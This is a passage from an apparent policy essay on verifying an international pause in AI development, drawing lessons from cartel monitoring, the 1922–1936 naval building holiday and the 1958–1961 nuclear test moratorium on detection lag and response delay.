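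The result holds only if evidence arrives as a steady noisy stream, the parties can react to it quickly, and the evidence depends only on their combined output, not on who produced what. Two countries that relied on the world price of AI chips and could restart their programs within days would come close to meeting these conditions. A whistleblower or an intercepted shipment would violate the first condition, because the evidence would arrive suddenly. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that in the model of Pearce and colleagues, some cooperation survives if sudden events signal cheating, but none survives if the only events signal good behavior and the parties move very frequently. In the second case, a single day without good news is almost no evidence of cheating.

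Slower reactions would restore some cooperation, and so would surveys that an independent agency published at fixed intervals. But both require that no party can look at the evidence early, or at least that none can act on it. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that if firms could secretly choose how soon to see prices, each would choose the shortest delay, and collusion would collapse. A government with its own satellites would struggle to convince a rival that it was ignoring their images between surveys.

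There is some experimental support for this. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had people play a market game with noisy prices and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. Being able to react quickly did not help them collude, whereas it had helped a great deal in the Santa Cruz experiment, where players saw each other's choices directly.

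### The railway cartel

The best-known test of trigger strategies comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads that carried grain east from Chicago. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in cost and demand alone could explain price movements. He rejected that hypothesis in favor of one in which the railroads switched between collusion and competition. According to Green and Porter, his estimates roughly match a cartel with a 2.5% chance each week of starting a ten-week price war, or about one war a year.

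This pattern fits the theory but does not prove that noisy prices caused the wars. Ellison (1994) reexamined the cartel and found some support for Green and Porter's explanation. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* points to a different cause. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railroads whenever the lakes were free of ice, and the number of weeks until the lakes opened helps explain when the cartel lowered its rates. The railroads could foresee the end of their most profitable season, much like parties to a pause with an expiry date. The arrival of new railroads also helps explain the cuts.

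The railroads' debts may have mattered too. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railroads with express companies, which were all creditors and whose cartel had no breakdowns in the same period. The railroads also collected figures on each member's share of the traffic, so they did not rely on prices alone.

### Sales reports and forced purchases

A century later, the makers of lysine, an amino acid, began their cartel by agreeing on a target price, but the price fell. At a dinner in Chicago, European executives blamed the American company ADM, whose representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was in fact overproducing, but the cartel learned that a low market price was not enough to prove it.

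The lysine cartel solved this by having its trade association collect each company's output figures every month. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that these rules changed two of the conditions that make collusion impossible in their model, since the members now received monthly batches of information about each company.

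The purchases mattered as much as the reports. *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies cartels, including those in lysine and vitamins, whose members know one another's sales but not one another's prices. It shows that, for a class of such markets, punishing everyone equally cannot sustain any collusion, but making companies that exceed their quotas compensate the others can. Compensation only moves money between members, whereas a price war lowers every member's profits.

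Reports are useful only if members believe them, so companies in one such cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales figures. Parties to a pause could copy the reports and the audits. Compensation would be harder to arrange. A company can easily buy a few hundred tons of lysine from a rival, but a government that has secretly trained a more capable AI system has no comparable purchase to make from the other parties.

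### Why cartels end

Good monitoring does not save an agreement that its members no longer value. In *The Great Global Vitamins Conspiracy*, Connor (2006) describes 16 interrelated vitamin cartels of the 1990s. Some lasted much longer than others. *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) estimates how much each member gained by continuing to collude instead of cheating. It finds that this incentive was probably negative in the vitamin C cartel when it collapsed in 1995, but clearly positive in the cartels for vitamins A and E and beta carotene until prosecutors ended them in 1999.

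New producers had entered the vitamin C market while demand was falling. Igami and Sugaya concluded that the cartel might have survived either change alone, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*. Both changes made future restraint less valuable. A pause among today's leading AI developers would face a similar threat from any capable developer that had not joined.

Many cartels last for years. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* reports that the international cartels of the 1990s in a sample by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow lasted eight years on average. About 79% of them exchanged sales information to catch cheating, and a third had agreed on transfers between members. But every data set that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed contains both short-lived and long-lived cartels.

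Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) separates cartels that the authorities broke up from those that ended for internal reasons such as defection, disagreement or the entry of new firms. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to end for internal reasons. This fits poorly with Green and Porter's model of trigger strategies, in which price wars hold the cartel together. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since cartels that already have trouble with cheating will retaliate more. Still, the finding gives little reason to expect a pause to recover easily from a round of punishment.

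The lag condition suggests that patience should matter, and *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* also reports that changes in individual firms' discount rates had a significant effect on how long cartels lasted. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), a study of more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that breakups were more common when real interest rates were high. All this evidence comes from discovered cartels, and those that were best at keeping their members in line may also have been best at avoiding prosecutors.

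### Getting back what a cheat has taken

Even the worst failures in these markets were mostly reversible. Stigler observed that once rivals detect a secret price cut, they match it unless the cheat withdraws it. Either way, the cheat loses its advantage, and the injured firms can win their customers back. A firm that learns of a breach six months late has lost roughly six months of extra profit.

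In a pause race, the same six months may give the cheat a lead that its rivals can never close. False alarms also do more damage. When a price war ends, the railroads can raise their rates again, but a government cannot unlearn what its scientists discovered during ten weeks of racing. If the parties to a pause followed the railroads' pattern of about 40 weeks of restraint and ten of war, they would spend a fifth of their time racing, and each round would leave both closer to breakout.

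## The naval building holiday, 1922–1938

A rival's battleship is harder to counter than a secret price cut but easier to counter than a decisive weapon. A navy that discovers one under construction can build its own, but this takes years. From 1922 to 1936, the five largest naval powers agreed to build almost no battleships. The agreement ended openly, when Japan left after giving two years' notice. Japan then began building, behind screens, the largest battleship in history, and the remaining powers had to decide how to respond without being able to see it.

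### Ten years without new keels

Under the Washington Treaty of February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy abandoned their building programs for capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty text on HistoryCentral bars them from laying down new capital ships until ten years after 12 November 1921, with a few named exceptions. Britain could build two new ships, and the United States could finish two already begun. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons.

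The treaty also held the American, British and Japanese battle fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The United States gave up 30 ships, 11 of them still under construction, according to the U.S. Senate. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation, saw that mutual cuts would make the United States less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

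In 1930 the same powers met in London and extended the halt through 1936. The new treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let France and Italy build some replacement ships they had been entitled to start in the 1920s. It also required Britain to dispose of five more capital ships, the United States three and Japan one.

### Why slow detection was tolerable

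Neither treaty provided for inspectors. The powers relied on official notices, newspapers and naval attachés, who were officers posted to embassies to gather information. This was good enough mainly because battleships took years to build. An American attaché reported in February 1937 that Japan needed three years to build a battleship and 12 to 18 months to build a destroyer (summarized by Warshipsresearch, 2024).

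Suppose a navy secretly lays down a battleship, its rival finds out after 12 months, and the rival needs six more months to lay down its own. If both build at the same speed, the cheating navy has an extra ship for 18 months. The treaty's replacement schedule would have left Japan with nine capital ships, so one more would have been a substantial but not overwhelming gain. After that, Japan would have faced an unrestricted race against a much richer country.

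Attachés could also learn a good deal by asking. Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, reports that the American naval attaché in Tokyo wrote to the Japanese Navy Ministry in the 1920s to ask how many aircraft and air stations it had, and received full answers. At one meeting, a Japanese officer proposed exchanging photographs of all ships and aircraft in service. Pyke rates American estimates of Japan's navy as only mediocre throughout the period, but an extra battleship would have been hard to miss. Extra tonnage was easier to hide, and both Japan and Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit while reporting that they complied.

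### Permission to exceed the limits

A member that feared a non-member's warship construction could do little under the Washington Treaty besides leave or ask for a conference. The London treaties of 1930 and 1936 added escalator clauses, which let members exceed some limits without ending the whole agreement. The text of the 1936 treaty is in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

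| | 1930 treaty, Article 21 | 1936 treaty, Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New construction by an outside power that, in a member's opinion, materially affects its security | A ship over the size or gun limits, "authorised, constructed or acquired by a Power not a party" |
| Limits a member could exceed | Total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Size and guns of capital ships, carriers and submarines, and some limits on cruisers |
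| Notice | The proposed increase and the reasons | The nature and extent of the departure and the reasons |
| Waiting period | None | Three months, during which members consult |
| Rights of other members | A proportionate increase in the same categories | To depart as far as each thinks its security requires |

Britain used the 1930 clause in 1936 to keep five cruisers it would otherwise have had to scrap. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan's ambassador in Washington replied that Japan would keep one old cruiser of 3,120 tons. This response was far milder than the grim strategy would require.

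The 1936 clause set a harder test in one respect. The 1930 clause required only that a government hold an opinion about its own security, while the 1936 clause required an actual ship, or at least a decision to build one, and an outsider could keep both secret. A separate clause, Article 26, did depend on a member's opinion that circumstances had changed, but by its terms it released the member only from its published building program, not from the limits on size.

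The 1936 treaty, which Japan did not sign, almost eliminated detection lag among its members. The 1930 treaty had required members to report new cruisers, destroyers and submarines within a month after laying the keel. The 1936 treaty also covered capital ships, and barred a member from laying a keel until four months after the others had received the details.

### Japan leaves, 1934–1937

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Treaty, which remained in force until the end of 1936. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, acknowledged in the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934* (1934) that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. On 15 January 1936 Japan also withdrew from a new naval conference in London, where it had demanded the same upper limit for all the main fleets. The United States, Britain and France signed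 the 1936 treaty two months later. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships but did not limit their number, so the building holiday was due to end that December.

The new treaty also limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan did not agree to it by April 1937. Britain pressed Japan in early 1937 not to be the only power opposing the smaller gun, according to a telegram in the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan refused, and the limit rose. By then Britain had laid down two battleships designed for 14-inch guns, and it completed them with those guns.

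Japanese planners wanted individually superior ships because they could not match the American fleet in numbers. They expected this advantage to last because, according to Trench Art's *Japan's Super Battleships Were Awesome—And a Waste*, they believed that the United States would never build a battleship too large for the Panama Canal. Designers began work on such a ship in 1934, while the Washington Treaty was still in force. The treaty did not forbid design work. The navy laid down the *Yamato* at Kure on 4 November 1937, ten months after Japan's treaty obligations ended.

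### Acting on a refusal

By January 1938, the American attaché in Tokyo was reporting two battleships under construction, both considerably larger than 35,000 tons. His British, German and French colleagues estimated 45,000 tons, while the Soviet attaché thought they barely exceeded 35,000. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, spoke in Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" (Hansard, 1938), but none of the three governments had proof.

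On 5 February they asked Japan for assurances that the reports were false. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), set a deadline of 20 February. If Japan did not reply, or replied without the requested information and assurances, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorized ships over the limits.

Japan refused a week later. According to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, it called the inference illogical, since a country might withhold information without having an oversized ship to hide. It also objected to being judged by a treaty it had not signed, and offered to discuss limits on total fleet size instead. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reports that Japanese naval circles later added that a weaker navy needs secrecy.

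Japan was right that the refusal alone was weak evidence. Suppose the three governments thought it 70% likely that Japan was over the limit. Suppose also that an offender would certainly refuse to answer, and that a compliant but secretive Japan would refuse 60% of the time. The refusal then raises the probability only to 80%.

But a rule that treats silence as a breach also makes secrecy less useful. Without the rule, Japan could have held its rivals to 35,000 tons until they obtained evidence from a photograph or a defector. Under the rule, Japan had to disclose its plans, lie, or release its rivals from the limit. However, a compliant country with other reasons for secrecy would be wrongly treated as in breach, and its rivals may then build ships that it feels obliged to match.

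The lack of proof also caused a legal problem. Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, wrote that Article 26 would leave the powers less open to legal challenge than Article 25, though he would accept Article 25 if the others preferred it. He proposed telling the other signatories that Japan's refusal left them no choice but to accept the reports. The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938) reported that Britain and the United States gave formal notice around 1 April, citing the absence of Japanese assurances. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit.

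During the three months of consultation, the powers argued about how far to raise the limit. According to State Department cables summarized by The Black Vault, British officials wanted about 42,000 tons, enough for a balanced ship with nine 16-inch guns, and thought the next sensible limit was about 47,000 tons, enough for twelve guns. They based these figures on what Britain could usefully build, not on any measurement of the Japanese ship. Hull had wanted no upper limit. On 30 June 1938 the three governments settled on 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Hansard records that Britain announced it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the present, and that Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day.

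### What they believed and what Japan built

The *Yamato* carried nine 18.1-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons, so the new limit was nearly a third below the displacement of the ship that had prompted it. The American estimates collected by NavWeaps did not improve steadily after that.

| Date | Source of estimate | Displacement in tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Attaché in Tokyo, on Japanese designs | 45,000–55,000 | Not given |
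| January 1938 | Attaché in Tokyo | Considerably over 35,000 | 16-inch |
| October 1942 | Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| Spring 1943 | Pacific Fleet intelligence | Not given | Nine 17.7-inch |
| February 1944 | Photo interpreters and ship designers | At least 60,000 | 18-inch |
| August 1944 | Office of Naval Intelligence | 40,000 | Larger guns discounted |

The 1936 estimate was closer to the truth than the 1942 estimate, made when the ship had been in service for ten months. The Japanese navy had deliberately called the guns a "special type" of 40-centimeter (about 16-inch) weapon, and an intercepted message using that name helped mislead the Americans. Pyke also blames mirror imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival would build what one's own navy would build. Even in February 1944, after an aircraft had photographed one of the ships at the Pacific base of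 Truk, experts estimated its size correctly but argued that such a design would be impractical. That June, a captured Japanese clerk explained the false name. By April 1945, American officers were planning for the range of 18.1-inch guns.

False reports circulated alongside the accurate ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Japan Builds New Fleet* (1938) cited an April 1938 United Press report that Japan was building a "hit and run" fleet that might revolutionize naval tactics, but no such fleet appeared.

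### How long the answer took

The detection lag was about three months if measured to Japan's refusal, the evidence the other powers acted on, and more than six years if measured to a good estimate of the ship's size. A government can use a refusal to decide whether to keep restraining itself, but it needs a good size estimate to build an adequate response.

The response delay depends just as much on what counts as a response. The powers freed themselves from the old limit four and a half months after the refusal, but the first American battleship over 35,000 tons, the *Iowa*, did not enter service until February 1943, five years after the refusal. The U.S. Naval Institute (1938) counted eleven steps before the Navy Department could ask for the money to build a ship. In August 1938, four months after the U.S. government invoked the clause, President Roosevelt was still expected to approve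 45,000-ton battleships only if satisfied that Japan was exceeding the limits, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Reaction To War Clouds; Impressive Building Programme*.

Breakout time is harder to define, because no single battleship gave its owner an advantage that rivals could never undo. The *Yamato* could not have given Japan any advantage at sea before it entered service in December 1941, 49 months after its keel was laid. If that is the breakout time, a five-year response leaves no response window, and the Americans would have been late even if they had discovered the ship on its first day. But they could have moved faster, since the *Iowa* took only about 32 months to build. A navy that started as soon as it was free to would have needed about 36 months from the refusal, which leaves a window of roughly a year. The refusal came well within that window, and construction took much longer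 than detection.

Smaller ships filled some of the gap. Two American battleships of the 35,000-ton type, with 16-inch guns, entered service in spring 1941. The advantage Japan had hoped for was also worth little in the end, since American carrier aircraft sank both the *Yamato* and its sister ship.

### An open choice

The order of events makes it hard to blame detection lag for the end of the holiday. Japan announced its departure in 1934, the restriction lapsed in 1936, and the secret ship came afterward. Hall's (1982) history of the treaties also dates the end of naval limitation to 1936. The holiday ended largely because of Japanese politics. *Lying to Ourselves* describes a navy split between a "treaty" faction and a "fleet" faction that bitterly opposed the limits, and Admiral Yamamoto, who negotiated for Japan in London, feared that concessions would get him assassinated. Better monitoring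 would not have made a 5:5:3 ratio acceptable to such opponents, who, like the makers of vitamin C, no longer thought restraint was worthwhile.

Mistrust may still have made a replacement harder to negotiate. In February 1938, the *New York Times* reported that Britain and the United States might have accepted equal limits in principle if they could have been sure that Japan would not build feverishly up to those limits while they built nothing. They never obtained that assurance. This is a newspaper's account of official thinking, and the fear it describes was as much about Japan building within the limits as about Japan secretly breaching them.

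Secrecy had a clearer effect on the 35,000-ton limit, which the remaining powers had hoped to keep. If Japan had been building ships of that size and had let attachés measure them, the other powers would have had no case for escalation. If it had openly announced a 64,000-ton ship, Article 25 would have applied without argument, and the new limit might have been higher or not existed at all.

The holiday is weaker evidence about whether the parties could have detected cheating, because no member is known to have secretly laid down a battleship while it lasted. It held until it expired, although simple theory predicts that a pause with a known expiry date will unravel as that date approaches. Britain laid down its two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so.

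## The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

A nuclear test is over in an instant, unlike the construction of a battleship. In 1958 the three countries that then had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, stopped testing them without signing a treaty or admitting inspectors. None of the three is known to have tested a weapon between 4 November 1958 and 31 August 1961. The Soviet Union then resumed testing with two days' notice, beginning a long series that it had prepared in secret. The United States detected the first explosion within a day, but took almost eight months to test in the atmosphere again.

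### Three promises

The Soviet Union was the first to halt its tests, by decree on 31 March 1958, but it declared that it would be "free to act" if the other nuclear powers continued theirs. The Soviet leader explained this condition to China's premier in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958). The timing favored the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests while the United States was about to begin one. President Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) that the Soviet government had put the promise in bold headlines and the exception in small type.

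The American series went ahead. In a newspaper interview attached to Arkadev's *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1958), Khrushchev counted more than thirty explosions in three months and declared the Soviet promise void.

By then Eisenhower had made his own offer in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). The United States would stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Khrushchev replied that a country needed exactly one year to prepare its next series of tests. A government that tests once a year gives up very little by pausing for a year, and can use the time to prepare.

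Negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that these tests relieved the United States of its obligation, but that the country would continue its suspension for the time being. Under the grim strategy, the moratorium would have ended in its first week. Instead, the Soviet tests stopped and the pause lasted nearly three years. The United States risked little by waiting, because it had detected the explosions within days and could reverse its decision if they continued.

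Britain instead tied its pause to the Geneva talks. R. A. Butler, the home secretary, told Parliament that Britain would not resume testing "so long as useful discussions continue" there (Hansard, 1959). The promise did not depend on whether another country tested, and Britain would decide for itself whether the talks were useful. Hugh Gaitskell, the opposition leader, asked Butler to rule out tests during the summer recess, since preparing one would take longer than the recess, but Butler refused.

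In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension to the end of the year, and Britain did the same. The Soviet government then promised not to resume "if the Western Powers do not resume", according to The Press's *Atom Tests* (1959). Time pointed out that this left Washington to choose between testing first, which would be a propaganda loss, and continuing the suspension without the inspections it wanted.

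American politicians disagreed about what to do when the extension ran out. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reports that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, called for underground tests and Senator Hubert Humphrey for another year's suspension. Secretary of State Christian Herter preferred to think of the moratorium as continuing from week to week, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. Eisenhower (1959) took a similar position in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*. The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce its intention first, and its weapons laboratories would keep working.

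For the next twenty months, the United States was committed only to giving notice before it resumed testing, and it had not said how much notice it would give. Fear of blame seems to have provided much of the restraint that a pledge would have. A paper published by the U.S. State Department warned that world opinion would turn sharply against the United States if it tested first, even underground. Soviet leaders made a similar calculation, according to the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). In early 1961 they probably expected the United States to resume testing soon and take the blame, which would free the Soviet Union to follow.

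### A fourth country tests

France had made no commitment to stop testing, and on 13 February 1960 it exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara. The UN General Assembly had passed a resolution asking it not to. The United States had voted against the resolution, and *French Sahara Tests* (1959), a briefing paper for Eisenhower, advised that a successful agreement in Geneva would best serve the UN's wishes.

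The French test released the Soviet Union from its promise only if "the Western Powers" included France. The Soviet Union did not resume testing, and the negotiations continued. According to Papers Past's *A-Test by France*, Moscow Radio called the fourth French test, in April 1961, a blow to the talks, but the Soviet negotiator in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, did not mention it. Three weeks later he warned that further tests by France or any other Western power might oblige the Soviet Union to resume. He argued that Britain and the United States shared in the results of the French tests, which both denied, according to The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961).

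So the first French test had little immediate effect, but it gave Moscow a justification for resuming tests that it could use at any time. The escalator clauses of the naval treaties had at least set out what members could do about an outsider, whereas the parties to the moratorium had never agreed how many French tests they would tolerate.

### What the other side could see

In July and August 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They recommended a network of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. Western scientists had first calculated that identifying underground explosions of one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) would take some 650 posts, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. The two sides compromised on a network designed for explosions of five kilotons or more.

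The table combines the experts' conclusions with what the CIA later reported about preparations.

| Activity | Signs of it | When they would appear | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion in the lower atmosphere, one kiloton or more | Pressure waves, a radio pulse and radioactive debris | Waves within hours, debris in 2 to 5 days by aircraft or 5 to 20 days at ground posts | Lightning and meteors produce similar waves, but not debris |
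| Underground explosion, five kilotons | Seismic waves | Within hours | Up to 10% of tremors this size could not be told from earthquakes |
| Underground explosion, one kiloton | Weak seismic waves | Within hours | Most would look like earthquakes |
| Preparing a test site | Construction and movements of staff | After months, or never | No promise forbade it |

Confidence in the seismic part of the system soon weakened. The experts had extrapolated from a single underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion of 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more, and its seismologists concluded that small explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes the argument that followed when the two sides met again in late 1959. Each fitted its own formula relating seismic magnitude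 M to explosive yield Y in kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge below that. At one kiloton they differ by about half a magnitude, which matters because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The 1958 experts estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans later put the number at 25,000 and the Soviet scientists at 3,000.

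The disagreement also affected what any compromise would allow. In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75. That limit corresponded to about 13 kilotons under the American formula, nearly the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but only about 7 kilotons under the Soviet formula.

Some of the dispute was about which data to trust. The Soviet scientists excluded readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from the explosions, while the Americans insisted on using all the readings. Barth found that the scientists divided along national lines on nearly every such question. The physicist Hans Bethe defended the most damaging American argument even though he strongly supported arms control. RAND Corporation researchers had calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a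 factor of up to 300. If so, a bomb twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima might escape detection by the network. Soviet scientists rejected the theory, and one suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal.

Inspections could have made up for some of this weakness. Suppose a country has 100 unexplained tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and foreign inspectors may visit the sites of twelve, a number the Western governments were ready to accept in March 1961. If the inspectors choose at random, any one test has a 12% chance of a visit, but they have about a 74% chance of visiting at least one of the ten. A country that needs a whole series of tests to learn anything useful therefore runs a much higher risk of having a test site inspected than one that needs a single test. The inspectors would still have to prove that the tremor was a nuclear test, which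 Scoville thought might require drilling many hundreds of feet for radioactive material.

Even research on better detection threatened the pause. Papers Past reports that when the United States planned underground explosions for this research in July 1960, Tsarapkin said the first one would free the Soviet Union to test. He claimed that the real purpose of the explosions was to develop weapons.

Suspicion of Soviet cheating grew during the moratorium without much evidence. *Test Case* (1961), published in The Spectator that July, described a series of claims leaked to American newspapers that the Soviet Union had been secretly testing all along. The kind of cheating that experts had spent three years arguing about apparently did not happen. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 includes none during the moratorium and dates the first Soviet underground test to October 1961.

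### Hidden preparation and an open break

The Soviet Union hid its preparations to resume testing. A week after the tests resumed, the CIA estimated that Soviet leaders had made the decision in late July and that work on the test sites had begun many months earlier. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later recalled that Khrushchev told weapons scientists of the decision on 10 July.

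On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, American intelligence had learned of the announcement in advance, but only early enough for the White House to publish a reply about two hours after it. The first explosion followed on 1 September. On 3 September, President Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, offered to ban all atmospheric tests immediately, without inspectors or new controls. The Soviet Union kept testing. Menzies (1961), in *Nuclear Test*, told the Australian parliament that four explosions in six days required long preparation, and that Soviet participation in the Geneva talks had for some time been a sham.

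The inference about preparation was sound, but the inference about the talks was weaker. The CIA called the site work contingent, and a government that expected the United States to resume testing would have had good reason to be ready. The United States had also kept its laboratories working, as it had publicly said it would. An internal draft by Bankhardt (1959), written the day after Eisenhower declared the United States free to test, mentions inquiries about how ready the country was to resume. If the CIA had photographed the Soviet sites in the spring of 1961, it would have learned that the Soviet Union could test soon, but not whether it intended to test first.

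The American response came in stages.

| Date | Step | Days since the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 1961 | Kennedy orders underground tests | 4 |
| 15 September 1961 | First American underground test | 14 |
| 2 November 1961 | Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 62 |
| 2 March 1962 | Kennedy announces that they will go ahead | 182 |
| 25 April 1962 | First American atmospheric test | 236 |

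The Soviet series, which was over by 4 November, included more than fifty explosions, one of them the most powerful in history at about 50 megatons. Soviet scientists had all their atmospheric results more than five months before the Americans had any new ones. Almost none of that delay was due to detection lag. Much of it was due to political hesitation, as Kennedy kept the offer of an atmospheric ban open for several days after the Soviet tests began and hoped to avoid adding to radioactive fallout.

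Advance notice did not help much either, because two days' warning is useful only to a country that can respond in two days. To prevent a head start, the promised notice period would have to be about as long as the other side needs to prepare.

### Weapons or Berlin

Soviet weapons designers had good reasons to want tests. The CIA listed missile defense as probably the most urgent need, followed by very large bombs, lighter small ones, and designs that used less nuclear material. It also thought the military might want to test weapons already in its stockpile. The American series of 1962 had some of the same purposes. In one test, a submarine fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead, and other tests measured the effects of high-altitude explosions.

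These gains were real but slow to take effect. The CIA thought new designs were very unlikely to affect Soviet military strength within a few months, since engineers still had to turn test results into weapons. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet series had brought substantial gains, and that the greater danger was another series with no American response. Bethe, who advised Kennedy, thought even this concern excessive. He said the value of tests had been grossly exaggerated because there was very little left to learn, according to Papers Past's *Value Of A-Tests Much Exaggerated*. Sakharov had told Khrushchev in July 1961 that resuming tests would mainly benefit the United States.

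If the military advantage was so modest, the Soviet Union may have had other reasons to resume testing. East Germany had closed the border in Berlin on 13 August, and Khrushchev wanted the Western powers to accept a change in the city's status. CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) attributed the announcement to his extreme concern that he would not get concessions. A parade of military aircraft, a larger defense budget and a halt to troop cuts had not moved the West, and nuclear tests were a stronger way to show resolve. Khrushchev also said his military leaders were pressing him to test, and China had almost certainly been urging him not to sign a ban.

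The two explanations are reasonably compatible. Preparations for the tests began months before the summer's confrontation over Berlin, so the crisis cannot explain them. The technical reasons for testing had been growing for years, but they do not explain why Khrushchev acted in August. The CIA concluded that political motives had added to existing military ones. In terms of the lag condition, the crisis raised the value of a breach and lowered the value of continued restraint. Khrushchev wanted everyone to see the explosions, and faster detection would not have changed either value.

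### After detection

Earlier in 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* had compared what a country could gain by cheating with the time its rival would need to respond. On this view, an agreement can tolerate some undetected cheating if the cheat cannot gain a serious advantage before the other side catches up. The moratorium mostly met this condition, since the Soviet Union gained several months of experiments but no weapon that the United States could not counter.

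Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection, What?" that the risk of detection deters a government from violating an agreement only if that government expects the response to leave it worse off. A democratic government may hesitate to respond because its evidence is disputed, because countermeasures are expensive, or because its own public does not want the agreement to end. Iklé also doubted that governments could count on world opinion to punish a violator.

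The events of that autumn supported him on the last point. The Soviet announcement came just before a conference of neutral countries in Belgrade, whose members were likely to object. The CIA thought that Moscow had accepted this in the hope that frightened neutral governments would press the United States for concessions over Berlin, and that the outcome of the conference tended to justify that hope. No one disputed the evidence, so the American hesitation had other causes. When the United States did resume atmospheric tests, Battle reported in *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* that its allies in the Far East took this as a sign of strength, but he also expected concern about fallout to grow in Japan.

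### Readiness as part of the 1963 treaty

After this experience, Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. The treaty that he, Macmillan and Khrushchev concluded in August 1963 did not provide for inspectors, but it covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side trusted its own instruments to detect. Underground tests remained legal, so the seismologists no longer had to settle their dispute. A party could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

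The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on the condition that the United States test actively underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, improve its ability to detect foreign tests, and keep the facilities it needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly. Kennedy accepted these four conditions before the Senate voted. The United States then maintained a base for atmospheric tests at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, along with specially equipped aircraft.

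Such readiness shortens the response delay, which protects a pause as much as an equal cut in the detection lag would. A government can prepare this way without its rival's cooperation. If the United States had been able to test in the atmosphere within two months in 1961, it would have started before the Soviet series ended.

But readiness also makes test preparations less useful as a warning. When both sides keep their test sites in working order, neither can tell from activity there whether the other is about to break the agreement or is only guarding against a breach. This uncertainty may frighten a country that doesn't intend to cheat, especially if it is less prepared than its rival.

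Readiness to resume testing is hard to sustain during a moratorium. In March 1962 Kennedy rejected the idea of another moratorium with preparations kept constantly ready, arguing that the best scientists would not spend years preparing experiments that might never happen. The 1963 treaty largely avoided this problem by allowing underground tests, which gave scientists work to do. Under a complete halt they would have no tests to prepare, so the time a country needs to respond is likely to grow the longer the halt lasts.

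## Treaty breaches that took years to confirm

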